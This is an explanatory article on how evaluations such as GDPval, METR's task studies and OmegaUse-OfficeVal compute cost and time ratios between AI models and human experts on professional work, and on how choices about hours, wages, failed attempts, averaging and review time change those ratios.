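# Cost and time ratios between AI models and human experts in evaluations of professional work

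## What a model-versus-expert ratio compares

In recent years, several research groups have given the same professional task to an AI model and to a paid person, then compared the cost and time each took. The task might be writing a legal memo, building a spreadsheet, fixing software or doing an engineering calculation. The groups usually report how many times cheaper or faster the model was.

The same tasks can yield very different ratios depending on what time is counted. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, found that GPT-5 was 90 times faster than human experts when only the model's running time was counted. It was 1.12 times faster when the count also included the time an expert needs to check the result and, if it falls short, to do the task from scratch.

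Two ratios express the comparison:

- cost ratio = human cost ÷ model cost, for the same task
- time ratio = human working time ÷ model running time, for the same task

The cost and time ratios divide the expert's figure by the model's, so a ratio above 1 means the model is cheaper or faster. Calculating both ratios requires the hours the expert worked, the expert's pay, the time the model ran, and the price of running it.

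Tom Cunningham's note *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, 2026) defines the cost ratio more strictly, requiring both sides to reach the same score. The ratio is the money a human spends to reach that score divided by the money an AI agent spends. (METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) A model that never reaches the score has no ratio, and the ratio can change with the score unless the agent reaches every score for the same fraction of the human's spending. Many published ratios instead divide average human cost by average model cost and report quality separately, so a ratio of 30 may describe a model that did worse work.

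The evaluations behind these ratios use different kinds of work. In some, such as GDPval, experts or computer programs grade finished work products. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR times people on software tasks and runs agents on the same ones. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index as evaluations that start from paid freelance projects, so that the market sets the human price. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets abstract visual puzzles for AI models, pays members of the public to try the same puzzles.

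### The model's side: tokens, effort and scaffold

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Developers usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it requests, and the company that runs the model charges a listed price per million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for example, lists $10 per million input tokens, the text the model receives, and $50 per million output tokens, the text it produces. Multiplying the tokens used by their prices gives the inference cost, the cost of running a trained model on a task. OpenAI also charges a separate rate for cached input, which is text the system has already processed.

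Most evaluations use inference cost as the denominator of the cost ratio. Xu and colleagues distinguish it from the value of the work and from the return a firm earns by deploying an agent, which also depends on human oversight, repairs, integration and maintenance.

Much of what current models generate is reasoning tokens, hidden working that comes before the answer. OpenAI bills these as output. A setting called reasoning effort, which runs from "none" to "max" on OpenAI's models, controls how much reasoning the model does. Raising it doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens, and therefore the bill and the running time. Higher effort does not always improve the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it helped on GDPval, but in *Buildrix* (2026), a small pilot on building-engineering tasks, the average score stayed between 76 and 79 at low, medium and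 high effort.

The choice of model can matter more than the setting. On the eight *Buildrix* tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 2.5 minutes and $0.04 a run, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 18.4 minutes and $1.31. Compared with the same engineers, Luna's cost ratio is therefore about 33 times Opus's. Luna succeeded in 62% of its runs and Opus in 78%.

A model's cost and running time also depend on its scaffold, or harness, the software that lets it use tools, keep track of its progress and work in many steps. The survey by Xu and colleagues cites a study, HarnessTax, in which the same model cost substantially different amounts under different scaffolds even where its success rates were close. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but that it publishes no exact times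 because they vary so much with the agent setup and the company that hosts the model.

### The person's side: the human baseline

The numerator comes from a human baseline, which is the recorded time, cost or quality of people's work on the same tasks as the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and giving them the same instructions, response format and tools as the model. Evaluations of professional work generally recruit specialists instead, who are faster, better paid and more skilled. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and how much time they had.

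The ratios change in proportion to the figures used for expert time and pay. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of tasks created by former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers, experts estimated that a sample of 96 tasks would take 1.70 hours on average. Other experts then did the tasks in an average of 1.37 hours. Using the estimate instead of the measured time would overstate both the time and cost ratios by 24%. *AlphaEval* (2026) multiplies US wages by 1.3 to cover health care, retirement and paid leave, which makes the cost ratio 30% higher than it would be with wages alone.

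Pay can differ by far more than that. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, had junior office workers in China complete 100 tasks with documents, spreadsheets and slides, and ran five Chinese models on the same tasks using the same scaffold. A task took a person 2.32 hours on average and had an estimated average market price of $6.86. The ratios below divide those figures by each model's average time and cost. Scores are out of 100, and the human workers averaged 27.79.

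| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost ratio | Hours per task | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.91 | $1.48 | 4.6 | 0.52 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.51 | $0.22 | 32 | 0.19 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.00 | $0.77 | 8.9 | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.48 | $0.61 | 11 | 0.18 | 13 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.82 | $1.76 | 3.9 | 2.28 | 1.0 |

MiniMax M3 took about as long as the workers, although Zhou and colleagues describe all five models in their abstract as "substantially cheaper and faster." No model came close to the workers' score, so none of these ratios meets METR's condition of equal quality.

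The human price also works out to about $3 an hour. GDPval values its experts' time at US median wages, roughly $54 an hour. At that rate, the office tasks would cost about $125 each, and Qwen3.7-Plus would look about 580 times cheaper instead of 32 for the same work.

### Percentages, fractions and hourly rates

Papers often report these results without a ratio. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks such as analysing data or designing a logo, and had AI agents do the same tasks. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task. An open-source agent cost $0.94 a task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper reports as savings of 96.2% and 90.4%.

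A saving of *p* percent corresponds to a human-to-model ratio of 100 / (100 − *p*). Some analysts report the model's cost as a share of the human's, which is the inverse of this ratio. The philosopher Toby Ord expresses an AI agent's cost per hour of human work that it does. Dividing the human's hourly pay by that figure gives the cost ratio.

| Reported form | Arithmetic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 96.2% cheaper | 100 ÷ 3.8 | 26 |
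| 90.4% cheaper | 100 ÷ 9.6 | 10 |
| 88.3% less time | 100 ÷ 11.7 | 8.5 |
| 3% of human cost | 100 ÷ 3 | 33 |
| $5 per hour of human work, where the human earns $60 an hour (invented) | 60 ÷ 5 | 12 |

Percentage savings make large differences in cost look small. The agent that is 90.4% cheaper than a human expert costs about two and a half times as much as the one that is 96.2% cheaper. A 99% saving means the expert costs 100 times as much as the agent, and a 99.9% saving means 1,000 times as much.

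The word "faster" can also misrepresent a time ratio. Wang and colleagues report in the body of their paper that agents took 88.3% less time than people, a time ratio of about 8.5. Their abstract calls this "88.3% faster", which literally means not quite twice the speed. The introduction describes agents as "88.3–96.6% faster", but the upper figure is the reduction in the number of actions (clicks, keystrokes, commands), not in time. The time and cost figures also cover different sets of tasks. The 88.3% covers only tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, whereas the cost savings cover all tasks, and the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

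The averaging method also affects the ratio. Suppose a model needs 30 minutes for a task that takes a human ten hours, and one minute for a task that takes a human one hour. The two time ratios are 20 and 60, and their average is 40. Dividing total human time by total model time gives about 21, because the long task accounts for most of the time in both totals. Patwardhan and colleagues divide the human average by the model average, which is equivalent to the second method. The office-task ratios in the table above are calculated the same way.

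METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon is not a time ratio, though it is easy to mistake for one because it is given in minutes and hours. It doesn't measure how long the model takes, which may be ten minutes or fifty for the same two-hour tasks.

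### One memo, two ratios

Two valid ratios for the same task can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A policy analyst who earns $60 an hour needs five hours to write a memo, so the memo costs $300. A model receives the same request and background files, 60,000 tokens in all. In six minutes it produces 18,000 output tokens, 16,000 of hidden reasoning and 2,000 for the memo. At GPT-6 Astra's listed prices, the input costs $0.60 and the output $0.90, for a total of $1.50.

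The time ratio is 300 minutes over 6, or 50. The cost ratio is $300 over $1.50, or 200. Both divide the person's time or cost by the model's running time or inference cost alone. Patwardhan and colleagues call this the "naive ratio".

When an evaluation times a person's work in full, the total usually includes that person's own checking, but a direct ratio leaves out the time someone needs to check the model's output. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for example, splits the recorded time of experts working without AI into reading the request, using the source files, doing the task, and verifying the result. The analyst's five hours would cover all four steps, while the model's time would not include anyone reading its memo.

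If the analyst then spends an hour checking the model's work and finds it good enough to send, the job takes 66 minutes and costs $61.50, so the time ratio drops from 50 to 4.5 and the cost ratio from 200 to 4.9. These are review-adjusted ratios, which include the time people spend checking the model's work and redoing it when it is not good enough. If she does something else during the six minutes the model runs, the job takes only an hour of her time and the time ratio is 5.

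A model ten times faster and ten times cheaper would raise the direct time and cost ratios to 500 and 2,000, but the review-adjusted ratios only to 4.95 and 4.99. The adjusted ratios can't exceed 5, the analyst's five hours divided by her one hour of checking, unless the checking takes less time. If she could check the memo in half an hour, even the original model would have a review-adjusted time ratio of 8.3.

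If the memo is unusable, she has spent the hour and still has five hours of writing to do. The job then takes 6.1 hours, and the time ratio is 0.82. In *Joules-to-GDP*, an expert's time with AI, including setup, waiting, review and correction, could also exceed another expert's time without it.

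## How the human's time and pay are measured

The human cost in a cost ratio is usually a number of hours multiplied by an hourly rate, and researchers often estimate one or both. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues calculated GDPval's average human cost of $361 per task from the experts' own reports of how long the work takes and from government wage statistics. OpenAI did not pay the experts this amount.

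### Estimated hours

For GDPval, OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years in their occupation (14 on average), who built the tasks from work they had done themselves. When submitting a task, each expert reported how long the work takes in practice. Several reviewers from the same occupation then checked the reported time and corrected it where they thought it was wrong. The average was 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours, for the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, called the gold subset.

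Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have reported too much or too little time. The reviewers could catch an implausible figure, but they were estimating too. OpenAI did use monitoring software to time the experts who graded the models' work, and they averaged 109 minutes per review. GDPval's review-adjusted ratios therefore combine a measured review time with an estimated working time, so an error in the estimate does not cancel out.

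In *APEX-Agents*, experts' time estimates were 24% higher than the times other experts then took. If GDPval's experts overestimated by the same percentage, the true average time would be about 326 minutes. GPT-5's direct time ratio would fall from 90 to about 73, and its review-adjusted ratio from 1.12 to about 1.04.

Estimates can also be too low. SWE-bench Verified is a set of problems from public software projects, with estimates of how long an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code would need to fix each one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that METR's contractors took longer than estimated on the easiest of these problems.

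The developers of *AlphaEval*, a set of 94 tasks from seven companies, started with estimates from an AI model. The model read each task's description, listed the professions needed and estimated the hours for each. Specialists in each field then corrected the estimates:

| Field | Experts' correction to the AI's hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | × 1.54 | The AI underestimated the complexity of trial protocols |
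| Technology research | × 0.80 | The estimates were slightly high |
| Recruitment | × 0.64 | A recruiter screens about 20 résumés an hour |
| Finance (one group of tasks) | × 0.50 | The AI overestimated analytical work |
| Software engineering | × 0.38 | Developers can reuse code from one task in another |
| Procurement | × 0.33 | The expert set an hourly rate, which implied fewer hours |

The AI's estimates were too high for some tasks and too low for others, so no single correction would have fixed them. Nobody timed the work, and some of the experts' corrections were also rough. The finance expert halved the hours for a whole group of tasks, and the technology expert cut every estimate by 20%.

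The totals in *AlphaEval* don't fit these corrections either. The paper reports that the experts cut the AI's overall estimate by 820 hours, from 3,240 to 2,420. But they cut the software engineering estimate alone by 1,512 hours, from 2,458 to 946, and the few increases elsewhere are far too small to explain the difference. The AI's original total was probably well above 3,240 hours.

### Timed hours

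METR's 2025 study used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

Ninety-seven of the tasks came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, and METR wrote the other 66, which take 30 seconds or less. One of the shorter tasks, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes a person about nine minutes. One of the longer ones, rewriting a trading program to run much faster on graphics chips, takes eight hours.

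For each HCAST task, METR calculates the geometric mean of the times of the people who reached the target score. This gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean suits a study that compares tasks lasting seconds with tasks lasting days. But an employer who hired both would pay for five hours of work rather than the four implied by the geometric mean, so a cost ratio based on it would understate the human cost.

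In the study, METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks rather than measuring it. They also assigned every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours and set the passing score at the average that people reached in seven to nine hours.

METR's participants knew their field but had not worked on the particular task before. Familiarity with the task can affect the time more than skill does. When METR compared people fixing issues in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a time ratio based on the contractors would be higher by the same factor for the same model run. The contractors are the better comparison for a company that would otherwise hire someone from outside, but the maintainers' times are more relevant to a team deciding whether to hand its own work to an agent. GDPval's experts are closer to the maintainers,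 since the tasks they estimated times for were based on their own past work.

Zhou and colleagues also timed people for *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, their set of 100 office tasks, but used rules that favour fast times. They recruited 20 junior workers, interviewed them, and had them complete sample tasks. The workers could not use AI. The procedure for each task was as follows:

1. Two randomly chosen workers did the task separately, and the researchers recorded their times.
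2. A senior expert checked each result. If it wasn't good enough, the worker revised it, and the revision time counted towards the total.
3. If the slower worker took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster one, a third worker did the task too.
4. The average of the two shortest times became the human time for the task.

Adding a third worker can lower the human time but never raise it. If the first two workers take two and three hours, the human time is their average, 2.5 hours. It falls to 2.1 hours if the third worker takes 2.2 hours, and stays at 2.5 if the third takes four.

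The workers also had a financial reason to hurry. Each day, Zhou and colleagues scored them on speed and on whether their work passed the first check, then paid the top quarter 1.5 times the base salary and the next quarter 1.25 times. The average time of 2.32 hours therefore reflects motivated junior workers working fast. An ordinary office worker would probably take longer, so the time ratios for these tasks are likely to be low.

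### Failed attempts

People often fail at the longer tasks. In METR's study, 286 of the 558 attempts (51%) on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, compared with 236 of 249 (95%) on tasks of 30 seconds or less.

METR drops failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. This makes sense because METR wants to know how long a competent person needs. A person may fail because they lack a particular skill, and the hours they spent are then a poor measure of the task's length. In a cost ratio, however, dropping failures understates the cost of human work, because an employer who pays by the hour also pays for failed attempts. Nearly all of the 2,529 hours went to the longer tasks, so METR's participants spent about 4.5 hours per attempt on those tasks and about 8.8 hours per success.

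Excluding failed attempts can also skew the data toward fast workers if people tend to give up after many hours, because it removes those slow attempts.

The rule for combining attempts can change a ratio severalfold. In an invented example, five people attempt the same task. Three succeed, after two, three and six hours, and two give up, after five and eight hours. A model does the task in six minutes.

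| Rule for the human time | Hours | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two shortest successes | 2.5 | 25 |
| Geometric mean of the successes | 3.3 | 33 |
| Ordinary average of the successes | 3.7 | 37 |
| All hours worked, divided by the number of successes | 8.0 | 80 |

Counting all the hours people spend is fair only if the model's failures count too. A ratio that includes the model's failed attempts but not people's makes the model look worse than it should.

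Zhou and colleagues had workers revise poor work until it passed, instead of dropping failures. The check was fairly loose, because they say an expert could not practically verify every detail. When they later scored the files with a computer program, even the best human submission scored zero on 29% of the tasks. The human score and the human time may also come from different people, because the score is from the best submission for each task and the time is from the two fastest workers.

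GDPval's cost calculation assumes that the expert's work is always good enough to use, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. They also left out of the gold subset any tasks that fell below their quality standards. Both choices make human experts look more reliable than they would be in an ordinary workplace.

### The price of an hour

GDPval prices experts' hours at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' median wage for each expert's occupation. This works out to about $54 an hour, the average cost of $361 divided by 404 minutes. GDPval notes that this probably understates their cost, since the experts are much more experienced than the typical person in their occupation.

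*AlphaEval* multiplies US wages by 1.3 to cover benefits, and Chinese wages by 1.45 to cover compulsory social insurance and annual bonuses. For each occupation, it uses the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile wage. At US rates, human labor for the 94 tasks would cost between $154,000 and $231,000, or about $64 to $95 an hour.

The total was less sensitive to the benefits multiplier than to the hours. Varying the US multiplier between 1.2 and 1.4 and the Chinese one between 1.3 and 1.6 moved the total by about 9% in either direction, while using the AI's uncorrected hours raised it by about 41%.

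Researchers can also assume an hourly rate for a type of specialist. METR, for example, uses $150 an hour when it compares spending on people and on agents. An assumed rate is simple to apply, and readers can easily replace it with their own.

A fourth approach is to use the price someone paid for the whole job, which requires no estimate of hours. SWE-Lancer contains about 1,400 software tasks from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients paid more than $1 million, an average of over $700 per task. The Remote Labor Index records both the price and the hours for freelance projects, but these figures are public for only ten of them. Unlike an hourly wage, a freelancer's price has to cover equipment, time spent finding clients and work that goes wrong. It also depends heavily on where the freelancer lives.

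The prices in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* are mostly estimates of this kind of market price. For about 20% of the tasks, the people who proposed them knew what similar work had cost on online platforms. For the rest, three experts each estimated a price, and Zhou and colleagues averaged the estimates after dropping any that was clearly out of line. Estimates of 30, 35 and 60 yuan, for example, would give a price of 32.5 yuan. The average price, $6.86, therefore does not depend on the workers' recorded hours or on what the researchers paid them.

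The expert's hourly rate can greatly change GDPval's cost ratio for the same tasks and model. GPT-5 cost about $0.76 per task, which is the human cost of $361 divided by GPT-5's direct cost ratio of 474. The table below changes only the hourly rate and keeps GPT-5's cost and the expert's time of 404 minutes fixed.

| Hourly rate | Where the rate comes from | Average human cost | GPT-5's direct cost ratio |
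|---|---|---|---|
| $54 | Median wage, as in GDPval | $364 | 477 |
| $70 | Median wage plus 30% for benefits | $471 | 619 |
| $150 | METR's rate for specialists | $1,010 | 1,326 |

The first row differs slightly from the published figures because the rate is rounded. Raising the experts' rate from $54 to $150 an hour makes GPT-5 look 2.8 times cheaper relative to them.

The same change has almost no effect on GPT-5's review-adjusted cost ratio, which is 1.18 at either rate. The expert who checks the model's work, and redoes it if necessary, also earns the higher rate, and the model's own cost is tiny by comparison, so nearly all of the costs on both sides rise in the same proportion. The choice of wage therefore matters mainly for direct ratios, or when the reviewer earns a different wage from the person who would have done the work.

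### GDPval's average task

Most GDPval tasks cost far less than the average of $361. In a separate table describing the 220 tasks of the gold subset, the mean value of a task is $398, but the median is $175 and the 75th percentile is $386. The most valuable task is worth $4,114, nearly 5% of the subset's total. The full set of 1,320 tasks is even more skewed and includes one task that takes 605 hours, or about 15 working weeks.

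A few long tasks have a large influence on any ratio based on average human cost. At GPT-5's average cost of $0.76, a task worth $175 would have a cost ratio of about 230, less than half the published 474. The real ratio for a typical task is probably higher than 230, because the model is likely to spend less on smaller tasks. The models' work is also least likely to match the expert's on long tasks. Their win rate was highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

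The same table gives the average time per task as 9.49 hours (569 minutes), 41% more than the 404 minutes in the ratio analysis, though both figures describe the same 220 tasks. The paper's introduction gives an average of seven hours, which fits the 404 minutes.

The 404 minutes and the 9.49 hours may come from different estimates. The 404 minutes is the time that the task's author reported, after reviewers had corrected any errors. The table labels the 9.49 hours "Avg time to complete", and this could be an average of several people's estimates, because Patwardhan and colleagues also asked experts to rate how long each task would take. Dividing the table's $398 by 9.49 hours gives $42 an hour, compared with $54 in the ratio analysis, which suggests that the table's dollar values and hours may not come from the same estimates. The definitions in the paper don't settle the question.

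The version of GDPval that Patwardhan and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026 has the same 404 minutes, $361 and 9.49 hours as their October 2025 version, but it explains the dollar values differently. The 2025 version bases a task's value on the "average estimated completion time", and the ICLR version bases it on the time reported by the expert who wrote the task. The ICLR version also adds that OpenAI paid all contributors at least $40 an hour.

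If 9.49 hours were the right figure, GPT-5's direct time ratio would be about 127 instead of 90. Its review-adjusted time ratio would rise from 1.12 to about 1.24, because experts would save more time whenever the model's work was good enough to use.

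## GDPval's direct ratios across model generations

GDPval uses the same human figures for every model, an average of 404 minutes and $361 per task, so its direct ratios change only when the model's time or cost does. From OpenAI's GPT-4o (spring 2024) to its GPT-5 (summer 2025), the time ratio fell from 327 to 90 and the cost ratio from 5,172 to 474. Over the same period, the share of comparisons in which expert graders preferred the model's work to the human expert's rose from about one in eight to about two in five.

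### The tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they took the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, up to a maximum of five. They used GPT-4o to classify each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 selected occupations, which include lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, film editors and concierges, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

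Experts in each of the 44 occupations wrote 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320, and each task went through about five rounds of human review. The ratios for GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 all come from the gold subset, which contains five tasks per occupation.

Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a rerun of the GDPval tasks by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes an example. The model acts as a touring band's sound technician and has to draw a one-page stage plan to send to venues. The request lists the five musicians and their instruments, microphones and monitor speakers, and explains where they stand. It also specifies the page layout, the label for each microphone and the direction in which to number the speakers.

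Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are more precisely specified than most real work and are "one-shot", meaning the model receives everything at the start and delivers once, without asking questions or revising. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval would start after that conversation and end before the client asked for changes.

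The tasks also exclude physical work and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. For example, GDPval can cover a registered nurse writing a care plan but not caring for the patient. The ratios therefore apply only to the self-contained part of each job that a person can do alone at a computer. The ratios also leave out the time needed to write such a complete request, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the requests.

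### The grading

Graders came from the same occupation as the task. They saw the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Comparisons took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so a grader familiar with these models could have guessed which deliverable came from a model. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

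Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate in their ratio analysis as the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's work *better* than the human's, and they give GPT-5's rate as 39.0%. But OpenAI later published figures for GPT-5 of 35.5% for clear wins and 38.8% for wins and ties together. The 39.0% is much closer to the second figure, so it probably includes ties.

### Recording the model's time and cost

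For each task, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three responses from each model through the API, then averaged the response times the API recorded and the costs on the invoice. Both model figures are therefore measurements, unlike the human's hours and pay. The models could search the web and run code.

The method worked only for OpenAI's own models. Patwardhan and colleagues say they ran Anthropic's Claude in its chat application, which doesn't show running times or token counts, because Claude handled files more reliably there than through its API. They ran Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in those companies' own applications for similar reasons. As a result, there is no ratio for Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the best grades, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues use OpenAI's models as a stand-in for advanced models in general and say they did not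 intend to compare companies on cost or time.

### Four OpenAI models

The table below gives the published win rates and direct ratios, along with each model's average time and cost per task, calculated from the ratios. For example, dividing 404 minutes by GPT-5's time ratio of 90 gives 4.5 minutes.

| Model | Win rate | Time ratio | Minutes per task | Cost ratio | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
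| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 1.2 | 5,172 | $0.07 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 2.2 | 1,265 | $0.29 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 2.5 | 480 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 4.5 | 474 | $0.76 |

GPT-5 cost $0.69 more per task than GPT-4o and took about three minutes longer, on work that GDPval values at $361, but its win rate was more than three times as high. An employer would almost certainly accept that trade, even though it cuts the cost ratio by more than 90%.

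Time and cost rose mostly at different steps. From o4-mini to o3, the cost rose 2.6-fold but the time increased by only about 20 seconds. From o3 to GPT-5, the cost barely changed but the time increased by about two minutes, or 79%. A single "efficiency" ratio would not have shown that GPT-5 was slower than o3 relative to the expert but no more expensive.

That result is a little surprising, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* reports that GPT-5 outperformed o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens in areas such as coding, visual reasoning and scientific problems. Similar savings on GDPval should have made GPT-5 cheaper and probably faster. One possible reason is that GDPval tasks require reading reference files and creating new ones, which adds input tokens and waiting time. The GDPval paper doesn't break down the time or cost, so this is a guess.

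### OpenAI's "100x" headline

When OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025, it wrote that advanced models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts." The time figure is close to GPT-5's ratio of 90, but the cost figure doesn't match any model in the table. GPT-5 and o3 were both more than 470 times cheaper than the experts. At a cost ratio of 100, a model would have cost $3.61 per task, almost five times what GPT-5 cost.

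OpenAI's headline figure understates the direct cost ratio in its own paper, which is unusual for a company announcing its own results. OpenAI doesn't explain the figure. It may have rounded to the nearest power of ten to get one memorable number for both time and cost, or left room for more expensive models. It noted that the numbers cover only inference time and API prices, and leave out the human oversight, iteration and integration that workplaces need. When the time and cost of checking and redoing the work are included, GPT-5's ratios drop to between 1.1 and 1.2.

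### Why better models had lower ratios

Because the human figures are fixed, a model that uses more tokens to produce better work has a lower direct ratio. GPT-4o has the highest ratios partly because it generates so few tokens. Unlike the other three models, it doesn't produce long hidden reasoning before answering. In Artificial Analysis's rerun, it used the fewest output tokens of any model, 268,000 for the entire evaluation. If the rerun covered all 220 public tasks, that is about 1,200 tokens per task, or roughly two pages of text, for work that takes an expert most of a day.

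Patwardhan and colleagues ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort raised o3's win rate by up to 4.3 percentage points and GPT-5's by up to 6.1.

Checking its own files also helped GPT-5. Many of its deliverables lost because of obvious formatting errors, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to:

- convert every page or slide to an image
- look at each image for cut-off or overlapping text
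- compare the result with the instructions
- start the checks again after fixing any problem

The prompt also included a note that there was no time limit. The model visually inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The win rate rose by five percentage points.

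OpenAI also had GPT-5 produce four versions of a deliverable and had another copy pick the best. Four attempts at $0.76 each cost about $3.05, excluding the judge, so this method would cut the direct cost ratio from 474 to less than 120. The time ratio would fall much less if the four attempts ran at once. OpenAI published no ratios for this method or for the improved prompt, but both produce better work while lowering the ratio.

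### GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 11, 2025) reports that the model produced GDPval work more than 11 times as fast as experts and at less than 1% of their cost, so its direct time ratio was above 11 and its direct cost ratio above 100. The model's work won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons, and OpenAI called GPT‑5.2 its first model to perform at or above human expert level.

The time bound is more informative than the cost bound. GPT-5 had already cost about 0.2% as much as an expert, so "less than 1%" is compatible with a cost ratio that fell by three quarters, stayed the same or rose. The time bound of 11, however, is far below GPT-5's ratio of 90. OpenAI would be unlikely to advertise 11 if its model were 50 times faster than experts, so the true ratio was probably not much higher than 11. At exactly 11, GPT-5.2 would have taken about 37 minutes per task, eight times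 as long as GPT-5.

This calculation assumes that OpenAI still used 404 minutes as the human's time. The announcement says that the speed and cost estimates are "based on historical metrics" and that speed in ChatGPT may vary. It doesn't identify the metrics, so the figures may not be measurements of GPT-5.2 on the 220 tasks. They are weaker evidence than the paper's ratios, which come from recorded response times and invoices.

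GPT-5.2 also ran under different conditions. OpenAI set it to "heavy" effort, the highest setting in ChatGPT Pro, and it had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 did not have. Both differences would tend to improve the work and make it take longer. The drop from 90 to about 11 reflects the new model as well as the change in how OpenAI ran it.

The improvement in quality depends on how one treats ties:

| Share of comparisons | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
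|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins for the model | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |

More than half of the 32-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from ties. OpenAI doesn't explain why graders declared so many more ties. Ties favour the model for someone deciding whether to use it, because work as good as the expert's is good enough. But GPT-5.2 clearly beat the expert in only half of the comparisons.

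GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version, gained another 3.2 points at twelve times the price per token. OpenAI gave no cost ratio for it, but if it used as many tokens as GPT-5.2, its ratio was a twelfth of GPT-5.2's. Patwardhan and colleagues cite a top score of roughly 74% in their 2026 conference poster, which is consistent with GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

### After December 2025

OpenAI's launch announcements for its next main models, up to GPT-6 Astra, contain no time or cost ratios comparing the models with professionals. OpenAI then dropped GDPval from the announcements in stages.

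| Model | Launch | GDPval result in the announcement | Input / output price per million tokens | Ratio against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% wins or ties | $1.75 / $14 | Time above 11, cost above 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% wins or ties | $2.50 / $15 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% wins or ties | $5 / $30 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Ranking against other models only | $5 / $30 | None |
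| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | None | $10 / $50 | None |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, which The Next Web (2026) covered on March 5, gives the win-or-tie rate and claims that the model uses significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) makes a similar claim about GPT-5.5 relative to GPT-5.4. Neither gives the number of tokens, minutes or dollars per GDPval task, so readers cannot tell whether the token savings outweighed the higher prices. GPT-6 Astra would have to produce 72% fewer output tokens per task than GPT-5.2 to match its spending on output.

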